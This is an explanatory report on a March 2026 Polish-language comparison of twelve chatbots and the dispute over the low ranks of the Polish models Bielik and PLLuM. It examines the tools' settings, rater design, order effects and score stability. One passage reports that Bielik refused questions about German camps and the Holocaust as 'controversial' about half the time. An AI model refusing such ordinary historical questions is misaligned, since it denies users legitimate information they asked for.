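# The March 2026 Polish-language chatbot test and the low ranking of Polish models

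## What was published in March 2026, and about which models

In March 2026 Marek Jeleśniański, head of the Polish training and software company Oxido, published a comparison of twelve AI chatbots on twenty tasks set in Polish. Jeleśniański (2026) asked them, among other things, to quote the opening of the national epic *Pan Tadeusz*, write a sales email and answer a question about VAT. Eleven people, including Jeleśniański, scored every answer from 1 to 10. The chatbots came from American, Chinese and European developers, and two ran on models built in Poland, Bielik and PLLuM. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with an average of 8.13, according to XYZ's *Why Polish AI doesn’t have to play catch-up*, an interview on a Polish news site. Bielik (6.38) and PLLuM (5.95) finished near the bottom, ahead of only the European model EuroLLM.

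The daily Rzeczpospolita published the results on 17 March, and press coverage focused mostly on the low rankings of the two Polish models. Both projects promote their command of Polish as a main reason to use them, so doing poorly in a test of Polish looked like a failure at what they should do well. Both models' developers replied within days that the Oxido test had compared things that were not comparable.

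### Models, tools and benchmarks

Much of that argument turns on what exactly the test measured, and a reader needs a few terms to follow it.

A model is the trained neural network that produces text. A tool is the chatbot people use, which combines a model with settings, hidden instructions from its maker and, in some cases, web search. ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, are different tools, but both ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 when Jeleśniański tested them, and they earned similar marks. Jeleśniański says openly that he tested tools. He argues that most people use AI through a web page, so he rated the answers they would get there. A bad answer in such a test may come from the model, a missing search function or an unsuitable setting.

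Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is the usual measure of its size. Centrum Cyfrowe (2024), a Polish digital policy foundation, describes them as the factors a model takes into account when it processes and generates content. Training adjusts them repeatedly to improve the model's output. Bielik has about 11 billion parameters, written as 11B. Centrum Cyfrowe notes that developers of the big general models assume more parameters make a better model. More parameters also require more computing power and money.

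An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. A closed model runs on its provider's machines, which may be more powerful, but users have to send their data there and accept the provider's terms. Both Polish families are open-weight and free to download, according to *Po co Polsce własny model AI?* (Rotkiewicz, 2026), an interview with the director of the computing centre Cyfronet. Several of their foreign competitors in the test are also open-weight, including Meta's Llama and the Chinese DeepSeek. Jeleśniański did not install any of the models himself and used both open and closed ones through a web page.

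A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which researchers use to compare models. The Oxido test also had fixed tasks, but they called for open-ended answers. People marked these using criteria and their own judgement, so the marks could depend on who gave them. Jeleśniański thinks benchmarks reveal little about everyday use, though he advises readers to consider his results alongside benchmark scores.

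### Bielik and PLLuM

Other teams had built Polish models before the Bielik and PLLuM families appeared. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) lists two, TRURL 2 and Qra, neither of which exceeded 13 billion parameters. Jeleśniański chose Bielik and PLLuM, the two that *Entrepreneurial strategies for national large language models* (Sułkowski and Ulatowska, 2025) treats as Poland's national language models.

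Bielik comes from the SpeakLeash foundation, which works with Cyfronet, the academic computing centre of the AGH university in Kraków. Sułkowski and Ulatowska class it as a community-driven project. According to an expert commentary printed with the XYZ interview, the team built the model without a large budget, on computing power that Cyfronet gave for free. Sebastian Kondracki, a programmer who co-created Bielik, heads the project. The first model in the line was Bielik 7B v0.1, with 7 billion parameters. By October 2024 the team had reached version 2.3, and the Oxido test used version 3.0. In March Kondracki told XYZ that version 3.1 was weeks away; it arrived in November 2026, with support for 56 languages and the ability to use external tools, as Szutiak reports in *Polski Bielik zna już 56 języków. To nie koniec jego możliwości*. Kondracki has since announced a model about ten times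 larger than the present one, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Polski model AI chce wejść do europejskiej czołówki. Twórcy ujawniają plany* (2026).

PLLuM, short for Polish Large Language Model, began as a government commission. The Ministry of Digital Affairs granted about 14.5 million złoty (under four million dollars) for a project running from 22 January to 31 December 2024, according to slides on gov.pl, the Polish government's website. The grant was partly meant to fund a Polish-speaking assistant for citizens. A consortium of Polish research institutions developed the model and opened a chat assistant to the public on 24 February 2025, according to *Polish language model PLLuM is available* (2025) from NASK, a state research institute in the consortium. NASK took over as leader at that point and still develops the model with other institutions, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Radosław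 Nielek* (2026). The PLLuM family is broader than Bielik's, with versions from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters. Jeleśniański tested only PLLuM 8x7B-2025, in its public chatbot, so the mark of 5.95 does not apply to the whole family.

The same gov.pl slides describe the two projects' models as complementary and list cooperation with Bielik's makers, including joint data collection and an exchange of know-how between the teams.

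### From the pilots to the newspaper

Oxido is a small company that runs training courses and carries out AI projects for clients. Jeleśniański is its chief executive and also works there as a trainer and consultant. He and the company paid for the test. None of the twelve models is Oxido's own, but the company gains from the attention. In a summary of the results, Jeleśniański (2026) says that what the team learned will go into its e-learning courses and client projects.

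The idea came out of that work, because course participants kept asking which model to use and whether the Polish and European ones were good enough for every task. Jeleśniański also came to think that the language of the answer matters more than the language of the question, and that a model's knowledge of Poland can differ from its knowledge of the United States. He ran a first pilot in October 2024 and a second the following year, and presented the results at a conference.

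Bielik did well in the first of these. Only three of the nine models tested answered a question about VAT rates correctly: OpenAI's o1-preview, Microsoft's Copilot and Bielik 2.3. Jeleśniański writes that he was very pleasantly surprised by Bielik's overall performance and that he congratulated SpeakLeash. Gemini, the winner in 2026, did not reach the top three in the first pilot and came third in the 2025 pilot. Pilots of this size prove little about any one model, but they show how quickly the order can change from one year to the next.

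While preparing the full test, Jeleśniański asked Bielik's representatives for an interview on 8 February 2026 and, by his account, got no response. He collected the answers of all twelve chatbots on 24 February, a year to the day after PLLuM's public launch. The evaluators then marked them, and the report went online on 9 March, less than two weeks after he collected the answers. Jeleśniański deliberately kept the schedule short because he wanted the results to describe the tools as they were at the time, and a new version may appear before the averages are ready.

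Rzeczpospolita covered the report on 17 March, eight days after it was made public. XYZ gives 17 March as the date of the report itself, which is why both dates are in circulation. The same passage in XYZ mistakenly calls Gemini 3.1 Pro "ChatGPT 3.1 Pro". The timing of the newspaper's coverage was awkward for Bielik's team, who were in the United States that day presenting their work at an NVIDIA conference. On 19 March, Jeleśniański published his summary, partly to respond to the press's interpretation of the test.

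### "Polish bots are idiots"

His English text gives the line he objected to as "Polish bots are idiots". The XYZ interviewer put it to Kondracki as "Polish bots are dimwits", evidently another translation of the same Polish phrase. Neither the text nor the interviewer names the outlet that printed it, so it is unclear whether it was Rzeczpospolita.

Jeleśniański wrote that his view of the results "bears no resemblance" to such headlines and that he strongly opposed this use of his report. He argued that users should choose a model to suit the task, that a model is not bad just because it is not universal, and that European models in general had done worse than American and Chinese ones. He added that he was rooting for the European models, especially the Polish ones.

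The report mostly supports him. In the English version, the discussion of the overall ranking does not mention Bielik or PLLuM by name and refers instead to "European models led by Mistral", the French company. Jeleśniański was most surprised by how well Llama and the Chinese model Qwen had done, and by how close they came to the commercial products. He had been advising clients who wanted to run a model on their own servers to consider Llama or Bielik, and after the test he kept Bielik on that list and concluded that Qwen would now join it. The bad news in the headlines was real, though. Jeleśniański says that the European models performed the weakest and that "there is no point pretending otherwise". He blames too little investment and unstable regulation, and expressly rules out a lack of capable specialists. The insult treated a low average score as a judgment of the models' intelligence,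 and it singled out the two Polish models even though all four European models had finished in the lower part of the table.

Kondracki told XYZ that after a YouTube influencer called Bielik "stupid", so many curious people tested it that their feedback helped improve the next version. He was more critical of the Oxido test, which he said "had a clear agenda", namely to declare Polish AI bad. There is little evidence for that charge. Jeleśniański had praised Bielik in 2024, asked its makers for an interview before he collected any answers, and kept recommending the model afterwards. An unnamed expert who defended PLLuM in the same article criticized the test's design instead, saying it compared the incomparable by grouping small open models with large commercial ones.

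That second complaint is more serious, because it would hold even if everyone involved had acted in good faith. Jeleśniański, Kondracki and the PLLuM expert all say that a model should suit the task. They disagree about whether it makes sense to give twelve such different products the same twenty tasks and then rank them. The answer depends a good deal on what the products were and how Jeleśniański had set them up.

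## The twelve chatbots and the settings they ran with

Jeleśniański put the twenty tasks to the chatbots on web pages that anyone can open, because he wanted the answers an ordinary user would get. He decided against using an application programming interface (API), which lets a developer's software exchange text with a model. An API would have let him choose the settings and leave out most of what a chatbot's maker has added. He accepts that his method tests the models only indirectly.

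The same model can answer differently in a chatbot and through the API because, as Jeleśniański points out, companies often configure it differently for each. OpenAI, for example, ties the size of the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) to the customer's subscription. That limit can hardly matter for a joke or a short email, but other limits that outsiders cannot see might. Jeleśniański does not know whether providers run reduced versions of their models on the cheaper paid plans, or how Meta and Alibaba, the company behind Qwen, have optimised the models in their chatbots.

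A mark in the Oxido test therefore covers the whole tool, including how long it reasons before answering and what features the product has. The product clearly affected some marks. One task asked for the content of a presentation about *obwarzanki*, the bagels sold in Kraków, and Claude delivered a ready-made presentation instead. Its marks varied widely, probably because some evaluators liked the initiative and others objected that Claude had ignored the instruction. Neither reaction has much to do with Claude's Polish. On a task about Polish IT companies, EuroLLM "returned errors instead of answers", in Jeleśniański's words. If he means error messages, the web page may be at fault rather than the model.

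ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot both ran on GPT-5.2, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much the product matters. Their overall averages were close, but they differed more on the ten work tasks. Jeleśniański also ranked the chatbots by points, giving two for a task average above 8.5 and one for an average from 7 to 8.5. Copilot scored 13 points on the work tasks, more than any other chatbot, while ChatGPT scored 10. Over all twenty tasks, ChatGPT led by 21 points to 20. Each tool answered each task only once, so chance may explain some of the gap. Still, the model seems to have had a large influence on overall scores, and the product could affect results on particular tasks.

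### The tools and their settings

Jeleśniański wanted the newest model in each tool, with settings as close as possible to the default. He added no custom instructions, chose automatic mode where a chatbot offered one, and let the tools that had web access use it. He used paid plans where he could, at about 20 to 30 dollars a month each. He picked the tools to represent the United States, China and Europe and to include both commercial and open models.

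| Tool | Model version | Region | Plan | Special settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GPT-5.2 | United States | Paid (Business) | Automatic mode |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | GPT-5.2 | United States | Paid (Business) | None listed |
| Gemini | Gemini 3.1 Pro | United States | Paid (AI Pro) | Most advanced variant; 3.1 had no other |
| Claude | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | Paid (Pro) | Extended thinking on |
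| Grok | Grok 4.2 (beta) | United States | Paid (SuperGrok) | None listed |
| Meta AI | Llama 4 | United States | Free | Thinking on |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | Free | None listed |
| Qwen | Qwen 3.5 Plus | China | Free | Automatic mode |
| Le Chat | Mistral 3 | Europe (France) | Paid (Pro) | None listed |
| Bielik | Bielik 3.0 | Europe (Poland) | Free | None listed |
| PLLuM | PLLuM 8x7B-2025 | Europe (Poland) | Free | None listed |
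| Hugging Face chat | EuroLLM 22B | Europe | Free | No chatbot of its own |

Gemini had no automatic mode. Users had to choose between "Fast", "Thinking" and "Pro". Google had released its newest model, version 3.1, only as Pro, so Jeleśniański could not test it on anything like a default setting. He used it anyway and admits that this gave Gemini an advantage from the start.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran with extended thinking on, and Llama 4 ran with thinking on. These settings let a model work through a problem for longer before it answers. Jeleśniański lists the settings without giving a reason for them.

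EuroLLM had no chatbot of its own, so he used it through Hugging Face, a site where developers publish their models. Its makers had not designed the page there as a product for the public, so EuroLLM fits his plan to test official tools least well. He included it because some European companies and institutions want to process data in a country that keeps control over it, and a European model may suit them.

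Qwen's page would not run in Vivaldi, where Jeleśniański keeps strict privacy settings, so he had to use Microsoft's Edge. He suspects the page contains many trackers and counts this against Qwen, although it should not have changed the answers.

He concedes that the twelve tools are "not exactly from the same tier" and advises readers to interpret the results mainly by product group and less by individual tool. The price of a plan does not explain the ranking, since Qwen and Llama were both free and finished second and third, while Mistral's paid tool finished in the lower part of the table.

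### Kondracki's objection

Kondracki, who heads the Bielik project, thinks the differences between the tools spoil the comparison. In the interview with XYZ, he says the foreign tools could search the web, while Bielik and PLLuM could not. When a task asks for something already online, such as the opening of *Pan Tadeusz*, a tool with search can fetch it, and a correct answer then shows nothing about what the model learned in training. A model without search has only its training to draw on. Kondracki adds that ChatGPT comes with a reasoning system, whereas Bielik is "primarily an engine" for others to build on.

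Kondracki also says that small models need "parameters" that suit the task. He means the options someone chooses when running a model, not the numbers it learns in training. One common option is temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. Creative writing and text analysis call for different settings. In large systems, according to Kondracki, other models make these adjustments, or the system bases them on the user's earlier conversations. Jeleśniański left the settings of Bielik's chatbot unchanged for all twenty tasks, which included writing a joke and giving a VAT rate.

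Kondracki compares this to a skid test between a car on summer tyres and one on winter tyres. The car on summer tyres does worse, but the tester learns little about the car. Kondracki concludes that Jeleśniański tested "the quality of the configuration", not that of the model or of Polish AI. The PLLuM expert XYZ quotes likewise points out that some of the commercial products can search the web and cite sources.

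In *LLM ranking*, the summary he published after the press coverage, Jeleśniański (2026) answers this kind of criticism by saying that "this is how a typical user engages with AI". Such a user uses the chatbot as provided and never changes the temperature setting. If Bielik's chatbot cannot search the web, the user gets an answer without search, and the mark should reflect that.

Jeleśniański and Kondracki largely agree about what Jeleśniański tested, but one argument supports a conclusion about products and the other concerns the models behind them. Jeleśniański's argument supports the conclusion that in late February 2026, a person who took an everyday request to the public Bielik or PLLuM page could expect a less satisfying answer, on average, than Gemini would give. This holds for Bielik even though its configuration was to blame, because users of a public chatbot have to use the configuration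 its operators chose. Kondracki's argument is a reason not to extend that conclusion to the models. A low average on a web page does not establish that Bielik has a poorer command of Polish, or how it would perform on a company's own server with a search function and suitable settings. XYZ did extend the conclusion to the models in its own summary of the report, which said that the Polish models "performed significantly worse in Polish".

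Each of them also claims too much. Jeleśniański's appeal to the typical user would be stronger if he had used default settings throughout. A newcomer with a free account does not get Gemini Pro, or Claude on a paid plan with extended thinking on. Every non-default setting he lists favoured a foreign chatbot, though the Polish ones may not have had such options.

Kondracki's complaint about web access applies to some tasks much more than others. Search can supply a quotation, a founding date or a current regulation, but it helps much less with a joke, a tactful email or advice to a manager, and such tasks made up a large part of the test. Even on the factual question about VAT, Bielik and PLLuM apparently managed without search, since Jeleśniański names only DeepSeek, Mistral and EuroLLM as having gone wrong. He does think, however, that internet access is part of the reason models have become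 better at questions about current law. He does not record which tools searched the web for which tasks, so nobody can work out how many points search was worth.

The effect of the settings is even harder to judge. Kondracki gave no figures for how much Bielik improves when someone adjusts them to the task. He told XYZ that many businesses already run Bielik with internet access and that it would then answer very accurately. He proposed repeating the test with Bielik given the same access as the others, but he had no results from such an experiment. Until someone runs it, his objection is a good reason to doubt what the ranking implies about the models, but not evidence that Bielik would have finished higher.

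A repeat of the test would now involve a newer Bielik, version 3.1. It can use external tools and has an explicit reasoning mode, according to *Bielik 3.1*, an article on the Polish business news site eGospodarka.pl. A model that can use tools can request a search from another program and use the results. Bielik's scores on tests of such multi-step work rose by as much as 45 percentage points, eGospodarka.pl reports. These changes bear directly on two of Kondracki's complaints, but they do not settle them for ordinary users, who benefit only if the public chatbot's operators have connected the model to a search engine.

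New versions also make the original results hard to check. The PLLuM expert in XYZ objects that others cannot reproduce the test, partly because Jeleśniański did not disclose the exact prompts. Jeleśniański offers the prompts and marking criteria free to university staff and students who want to replicate his work. They could repeat the procedure, but they could not count on testing the February 2026 versions, because a public web page generally serves the current one.

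### The play-off

After seeing the evaluators' preliminary results, Jeleśniański wanted to check whether Gemini had won only because it ran in its most advanced version. He set up a second round, which he calls a play-off, with advanced versions of the competing models. Besides Gemini 3.1 Pro, it included GPT-5.2 Thinking, Claude Opus 4.6, the Expert version of Grok 4.2 and GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI had released only days before the report came out. Extended thinking was on for both GPT models and for Opus. Jeleśniański was the only evaluator in this round.

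Gemini stayed in first place. Opus 4.6 scored clearly higher than Sonnet 4.6, the Claude model used in the main test, but the advanced versions in ChatGPT and Grok did not score significantly higher than the ordinary ones. GPT-5.4 did slightly better than GPT-5.2. Jeleśniański concluded that the choice of Gemini Pro had not significantly affected the final ranking, "if my assessments can be trusted".

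One person's marks are weak evidence for that, and he doesn't describe any step to hide the models' names from himself in this round. He sensibly recommends comparing the play-off scores with his own earlier marks rather than with the averages of all eleven evaluators. He says that he likes the style of OpenAI's models and that this shows in the difference between his marks and the group's. If his taste had decided the play-off, a GPT model would probably have won, so the fact that none did makes the result a little more credible.

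The play-off shows only that stronger rivals did not catch Gemini Pro. It cannot show where a lighter Gemini would have finished, because version 3.1 had no lighter variant to test. The Polish models did not take part, so the play-off does not address Kondracki's objection to their place in the table.

The test offers a little evidence on how much models and settings matter. Sonnet and Opus ran in the same tool, on the same plan and with extended thinking on, and Jeleśniański still saw a clear difference between them. When he switched GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT from automatic mode to extended thinking, his marks changed little. Both results suggest that the model can matter more than the settings, but they come from large commercial systems, and Kondracki's argument about settings concerns small models.

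The 320 evaluated responses reported in Jeleśniański's summary include those from the play-off. In the main test, twelve tools each answered twenty tasks, giving 240 responses. The play-off added 80 more from four new models, as Gemini 3.1 Pro had already answered all twenty tasks. The summary lists eleven evaluators alongside the 320 responses, but only Jeleśniański marked the 80 added in the play-off, while all eleven marked the original 240. The 80 added responses do not count towards the averages in the main ranking.

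## How eleven people turned answers into scores

Jeleśniański and ten volunteers marked the 240 answers from the main test. When inviting the volunteers, he looked for a mix of professions and levels of experience with language models, because he wanted marks close to those a typical chatbot user would give. Each rater received an Excel file with one tab summarising the marks and twenty tabs that each contained a prompt and its twelve answers. Labels such as "Model 1" and "Model 2" replaced the tools' names.

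The raters marked every answer from 1 to 10. To make their standards more consistent, Jeleśniański gave them written criteria, along with model answers for the strictly factual questions, so they could check an answer about VAT rates, for example, against a key. Advice for a future entrepreneur was also fairly easy to check, because it had to be a single, concrete suggestion that applied before the company existed. Criteria help less with jokes. Jeleśniański looked at whether the jokes relied on harmful stereotypes about Poles, while another rater may have asked only whether they were funny.

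The raters had about 32 hours to return the file, and the marking took each of them at least several hours. Eight hours of marking allowed two minutes per answer, which is enough to rate a joke but not to check the founders and founding dates of five Polish IT companies. PLLuM's answer to that task included a company called Silentium with incorrect details, probably a confusion with the brand SilentiumPC. Jeleśniański found the answer hard to verify and warned that a reader could easily believe it. PLLuM still scored about as well on that task as the commercial models. Jeleśniański also says the raters had trouble marking corrections of a difficult, error-filled Polish text, and he thinks this is why their marks for it varied so much.

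### An average borrowed from ski jumping

For each answer, Jeleśniański dropped one highest and one lowest mark, as ski jumping does with judges' style marks, and averaged the remaining nine. Statisticians call the result a trimmed mean.

If the eleven raters give an answer 2, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 10, the marks add up to 75 and the ordinary average is 6.8. The trimmed mean leaves out the 2 and the 10. The other nine marks add up to 63, so the trimmed mean is 7.0. If two raters had given a 2, only one of those marks would have been left out.

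The rule protects against a careless rater, for example one who types a mark into the wrong row. If the lowest mark in the example were a 1 instead of a 2, the ordinary average would fall to 6.7, but the trimmed mean would stay at 7.0. The rule can also remove a sincere minority opinion. Claude's advert for business travel by train got the best marks overall, but Jeleśniański rated it almost the worst. If his mark was the lowest of the eleven for that advert, the rule excluded it.

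Trimming does not correct a bias that most raters share. If something about the test led all eleven to mark the answer in the example one point too high (with 10 still the maximum), the trimmed mean would rise to 8.0, because the nine marks left after trimming would all be too high. This matters because Jeleśniański mentions the ski-jumping rule as a safeguard immediately after raising the problem of the order in which the raters saw the answers.

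### Qwen first, Llama last

Jeleśniański drew the order of the models at random before the test began, and every rater's file listed the answers in that order, with Qwen first and Llama last. These two models took second and third place in the test, which surprised him. They rank much lower in PLCC, a Polish benchmark that scores short answers by fixed rules, so a rater's fatigue or memory can't affect the scores. Jeleśniański's explanation is that some models do best at everyday tasks. The order of the answers could also explain the difference, and he acknowledges the risk of primacy and recency effects.

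Research on memory has found that people remember the first items in a sequence (the primacy effect) and the last (the recency effect) better than those in between. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, cite earlier studies in which people also gave higher grades to the items they remembered better. If that happened here, Qwen and Llama had an advantage over the ten tools between them, including Bielik and PLLuM.

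Their own experiments suggest something different about the item rated first. They recruited 240 people online and showed each of them five circles of different sizes, one at a time, covering all 120 possible orders across the group. Participants rated each circle's size relative to the whole set on a ten-step scale and could not change earlier answers. Scores for the first circle were bunched together, apparently because people were saving the ends of the scale for something more extreme. When shown late, the largest circle scored higher and the two smallest scored lower.

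Wang and Pananjady describe this with a simple formula. A rater who starts with no idea of the general standard gives the item in position *t* a score of

*r* / (*t* + 1),

where *r* is the item's rank among those seen so far, counted from the worst. The first item always gets 1/2, however good it is, because the rater has nothing to compare it with. If the best of twelve items comes last, it gets 12/13, or about 0.92. By this reasoning a strong answer from Qwen would have lost marks by coming first, and a strong answer from Llama would have gained by coming last.

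Research on university grading suggests the opposite for Llama. Pei, Wang and Li (2023), in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, studied marks from a large American university whose software lists students' work by surname. Work graded later got lower scores and less polite comments. When some graders worked from Z to A, students at the start of the alphabet lost out instead, which is good evidence that the order itself was responsible. Students graded later also complained about their marks more often, so the graders had probably not just become better at spotting mistakes. If the Oxido raters tired in the same way as they went down each tab, Llama's scores suffered most.

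The size of the effect also differs greatly between these studies. According to the American broadcaster KQED, students with surnames from U to Z lost about 0.6 points out of 100 compared with those from A to E. On the Oxido scale that would be about 0.06 of a mark, too little to matter much. In another of Wang and Pananjady's experiments, 25 people saw the same five large circles twice in a row without being told, and their average rating fell by more than a full mark, from 7.94 to 6.78. However, they had instructions to judge each circle against the others, whereas university graders usually have some standard for what a good essay looks like. The Oxido raters probably worked more like the graders on factual tasks, where they had a key, and more like the people judging circles when they marked jokes and adverts.

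People also judge lists of answers in search engine research. *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* (2022) describes an early study in which people judging documents avoided very high and very low scores at first, in case they needed them later. It also cites an experiment that found no order effects with five documents or with seventy-five. The researchers suspected that exhaustion had made people careless with the seventy-five. Order effects apparently did appear with lists of lengths in between, and each Oxido tab had twelve answers.

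So it is impossible to say whether Qwen and Llama gained or lost from their places in the draw, or by how much. Two things suggest the effect was modest. The raters could see all twelve answers and go back to change a mark, which the people judging circles could not do. Qwen's results also varied from task to task while its place in the draw stayed the same. It ranked first for facts about Poland but only around the middle for a sales email.

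The fixed order may have caused another problem. If "Model 1" meant Qwen on every tab, as the single draw suggests, raters could have formed an opinion of it over the twenty tasks, even though the label hid the brand. A rater who liked Model 1's first few answers could have expected the next one to be good too.

Shuffling the answers separately for each rater and each tab would have dealt with both problems. Eleven raters and twenty tabs make 220 lists, so each tool would have come first about 18 times and last about 18 times, and any advantage of position would have largely evened out. Jeleśniański could also have measured the effect he warned about by comparing the marks Qwen received in first place with those it received elsewhere. A single random draw neither evens out the effect nor allows it to be measured. Wang and Pananjady point out that a random order is fair on average over many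 contests, but a single contest still uses one particular order.

### One answer for each task

Each tool answered each task once. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good answer one time and a poor one another. For example, one task asked about the German camps in occupied Poland and included three more questions about the Holocaust. Bielik refused, in English, on the grounds that the topic was controversial. When Jeleśniański repeated the prompt while writing his report, Bielik refused about half the time and otherwise answered correctly.

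Its mark for that task was therefore close to a coin toss. Each task counts for one twentieth of the overall average, so if a refusal earned a 2 and a correct answer an 8, for example, the difference would be 0.3 points overall. That is most of the 0.43-point gap between Bielik and PLLuM. He does not report repeating other prompts, so it is unclear how much the other tools' answers would have varied.

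For a future edition, Jeleśniański is considering an application that would let raters evaluate three "rotating" answers from each model. If Bielik refuses half the time, the chance of seeing only refusals would drop from one in two to one in eight. Raters would have much more to read, with 720 answers if every rater marked all of them. He could avoid that by showing each rater only one of the three, but it would be harder to tell whether two raters disagreed about quality or had read different answers.

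The report gives no margins of error either. Its charts show the range of marks left after trimming for each task, which indicates where the raters disagreed, but not how much an average might change with a different group of raters. The eleven marks in the example above have a standard error of about 0.6, so another eleven people could easily produce an average half a point higher or lower. Averages over twenty tasks are steadier, but the same eleven people gave all 2,640 marks in the main test, so any preference they shared, say for longer answers, would carry over from one task to the next.

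### The raters and the reproducibility dispute

Jeleśniański chose whom to invite, so the eleven raters were not a random sample of Polish chatbot users. People who will spend hours marking chatbot answers for an AI trainer are probably more interested in the technology than most. He thanks the raters by first name and says little else about them, so readers cannot judge how varied the group was. He also thanks a collaborator who helped develop the test's assumptions and whose first name appears in the list of raters. If this is the same person, two of the eleven helped to design the test they were marking.

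Jeleśniański was both an organizer of the test and one of its raters. He calls his marks "blind evaluations", but he also collected answers and drew the order of the models, and he does not explain how he avoided knowing which tool had produced which answer. His liking for the style of OpenAI's models may have affected his marks, but they could not change the averages much, because he was one of eleven raters and the trimming removed his mark whenever it was the sole highest or lowest. He also published his own averages separately, and they put the models in a slightly different order. He had more influence through the tasks and marking criteria, which he and his team wrote and which also guided the other ten raters.

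The expert who defended PLLuM in XYZ objected to the undisclosed prompts and also argued that the test "has no scientific character", because nobody can reproduce it or verify it independently, and no other researchers reviewed it before publication.

Jeleśniański offers the full prompts and criteria only to universities, so a journalist or a company that makes one of the models cannot repeat the test exactly. People who build benchmarks often have a good reason to keep their questions private, since developers could otherwise train a model on them. Jeleśniański does not give this or any other reason for the restriction.

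The missing marks make his results harder to check than the missing prompts do. The public report contains averages and ranges but not the mark each rater gave each answer. With those marks, anyone could recalculate the ranking without the trimming, see how far the raters agreed and work out the margins of error. Publishing them would have taken him almost no effort, and he could have left out the raters' names. The other materials he offers to universities may include them, but he does not say so.

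Peer review usually takes months, so it would have conflicted with his short schedule. He does not present the test as a scientific paper, acknowledges that some of the marking was highly subjective and invites suggestions for improving the method. That is reasonable for a consumer test, but such a test gives less support to a newspaper story about which country's models are better.

### Marks or votes

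Jeleśniański considered using the method of Arena, a website for comparing AI models, where a user sees two anonymous answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. He rejected it, writing that the answers to some of his tasks were so evenly matched that the choice would have been partly random. He wanted raters to be able to give scores.

His reason is not very convincing on its own. If two answers are equally good, the votes should split about evenly, which is an accurate result. Voting also avoids the problem that a strict rater's mark of 6 may mean the same as a generous rater's 8. Wang and Pananjady cite research in grading and other fields in which asking people to rank or compare work was more effective than asking for scores.

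Comparing the answers in pairs would have required the same amount of reading. Twelve answers form 66 possible pairs, which makes 1,320 pairs over twenty tasks. Split among eleven raters, that is 120 pairs each, or 240 answers, as many as each rater read anyway. But each pair would have received only one vote per task, and one vote is weak evidence of which chatbot was better at writing a joke or a sales email. With marks, all eleven raters judged every answer, which suits a report that discusses each task separately.

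A better argument for marks, which Jeleśniański does not make, is that they can show when every answer is bad. A vote only shows which answer is better, so one of twelve bad jokes would still win. The two humour tasks in the Oxido test, a joke and a funny radio script, averaged 4.4 out of 10. One of his main conclusions, that no model could be funny in Polish, could not have come from votes alone.

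Votes are more practical when a program does the judging. Smits and Walkowiak (2026) compared models including Bielik and PLLuM on 1,000 Polish questions, which the models answered with the help of passages from Wikipedia. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the answers in pairs, and the researchers took steps to reduce bias in its choices. They then turned the results into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry method, which gives each model a strength *s* and assumes that model A beats model B with probability

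*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

The method finds the strengths that best fit all the wins and losses, so it can rank two models even if they are rarely compared directly. A model twice as strong as its opponent should win two comparisons out of three. Eleven people could not have judged 1,000 questions in 32 hours, but Jeleśniański wanted the opinions of Polish users, which GPT-4o's preferences do not represent.

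## The ranking and how firm it is

Jeleśniański ranked the chatbots by their average score across twenty tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first, followed by Qwen 3.5 Plus and Llama 4. ChatGPT with GPT-5.2, Grok 4.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Microsoft 365 Copilot came next and finished close together. DeepSeek, Mistral, Bielik, PLLuM and EuroLLM followed, in that order.

XYZ printed four of the averages: 8.13 for Gemini, 7.66 for GPT-5.2, 6.38 for Bielik and 5.95 for PLLuM. Qwen and Llama came second and third, so their averages must lie between 7.66 and 8.13. Jeleśniański also gives an average for each of his ten task categories, which together imply an average of about 7.0 for all twelve tools. Bielik therefore scored about 0.6 below that average, PLLuM 1.0 below and Gemini 1.1 above.

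Bielik came tenth of twelve and PLLuM eleventh. EuroLLM, a pan-European model that Jeleśniański describes as clearly still at an early stage, came last. Bielik and PLLuM have the two lowest of the four printed figures, so a reader who saw only those could easily conclude that the Polish models came last. XYZ wrote that the Polish models had done worse than their "Western counterparts" but did not mention that EuroLLM, one of those counterparts, had done worse still. Finishing ahead of EuroLLM does little for the Polish models' reputation, since it was a weak competitor that more or less invented new tax reliefs when asked about VAT rates.

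### How much one answer can change

If a tool gets a 1 for an answer where a decent one would have got an 8, its overall average falls by 7/20, or 0.35. The sums below use these two marks as illustrations, not as the marks the raters gave.

Bielik had two obvious failures, its refusal to answer the questions about the Holocaust and its attempt to quote *Pan Tadeusz*. If both answers had risen from 1 to 8, its average would have been

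6.38 + 2 × 0.35 = 7.08.

That is about the average for all the chatbots tested, and it might have put Bielik ahead of Mistral and DeepSeek. GPT-5.2 would still have been 0.58 ahead. Bielik would have needed four such fixes to overtake it and five to match Gemini.

Even this calculation favors Bielik, because it corrects only Bielik's failures. Other tools had weak areas too. DeepSeek, for example, did very badly on current facts about Poland, and nine of the twelve tools averaged less than 5 for their jokes. Replacing every tool's two worst answers with good ones would raise all the scores, so Bielik would gain less ground than the calculation suggests.

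The order of the two Polish models is much less secure. Bielik's lead over PLLuM is 0.43, or 8.6 marks over the twenty tasks, little more than the 7 marks lost in one failed task. With one failure corrected, PLLuM would have scored 6.30, just behind Bielik. The top of the table is just as close. Gemini could have lost first place through one bad answer, since it led GPT-5.2 by 0.47, or 9.4 marks in all, and Qwen and Llama both finished between them.

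Chance differences between one answer and the next matter too. Their size is unknown, because each tool answered each task only once, but a guess shows what they could do. Suppose that a tool's mark for a task has a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from its usual level) of 1.5 from one attempt to the next. Over twenty tasks most of the good and bad luck cancels out, and the standard deviation of the average is

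1.5 / √20 ≈ 0.34.

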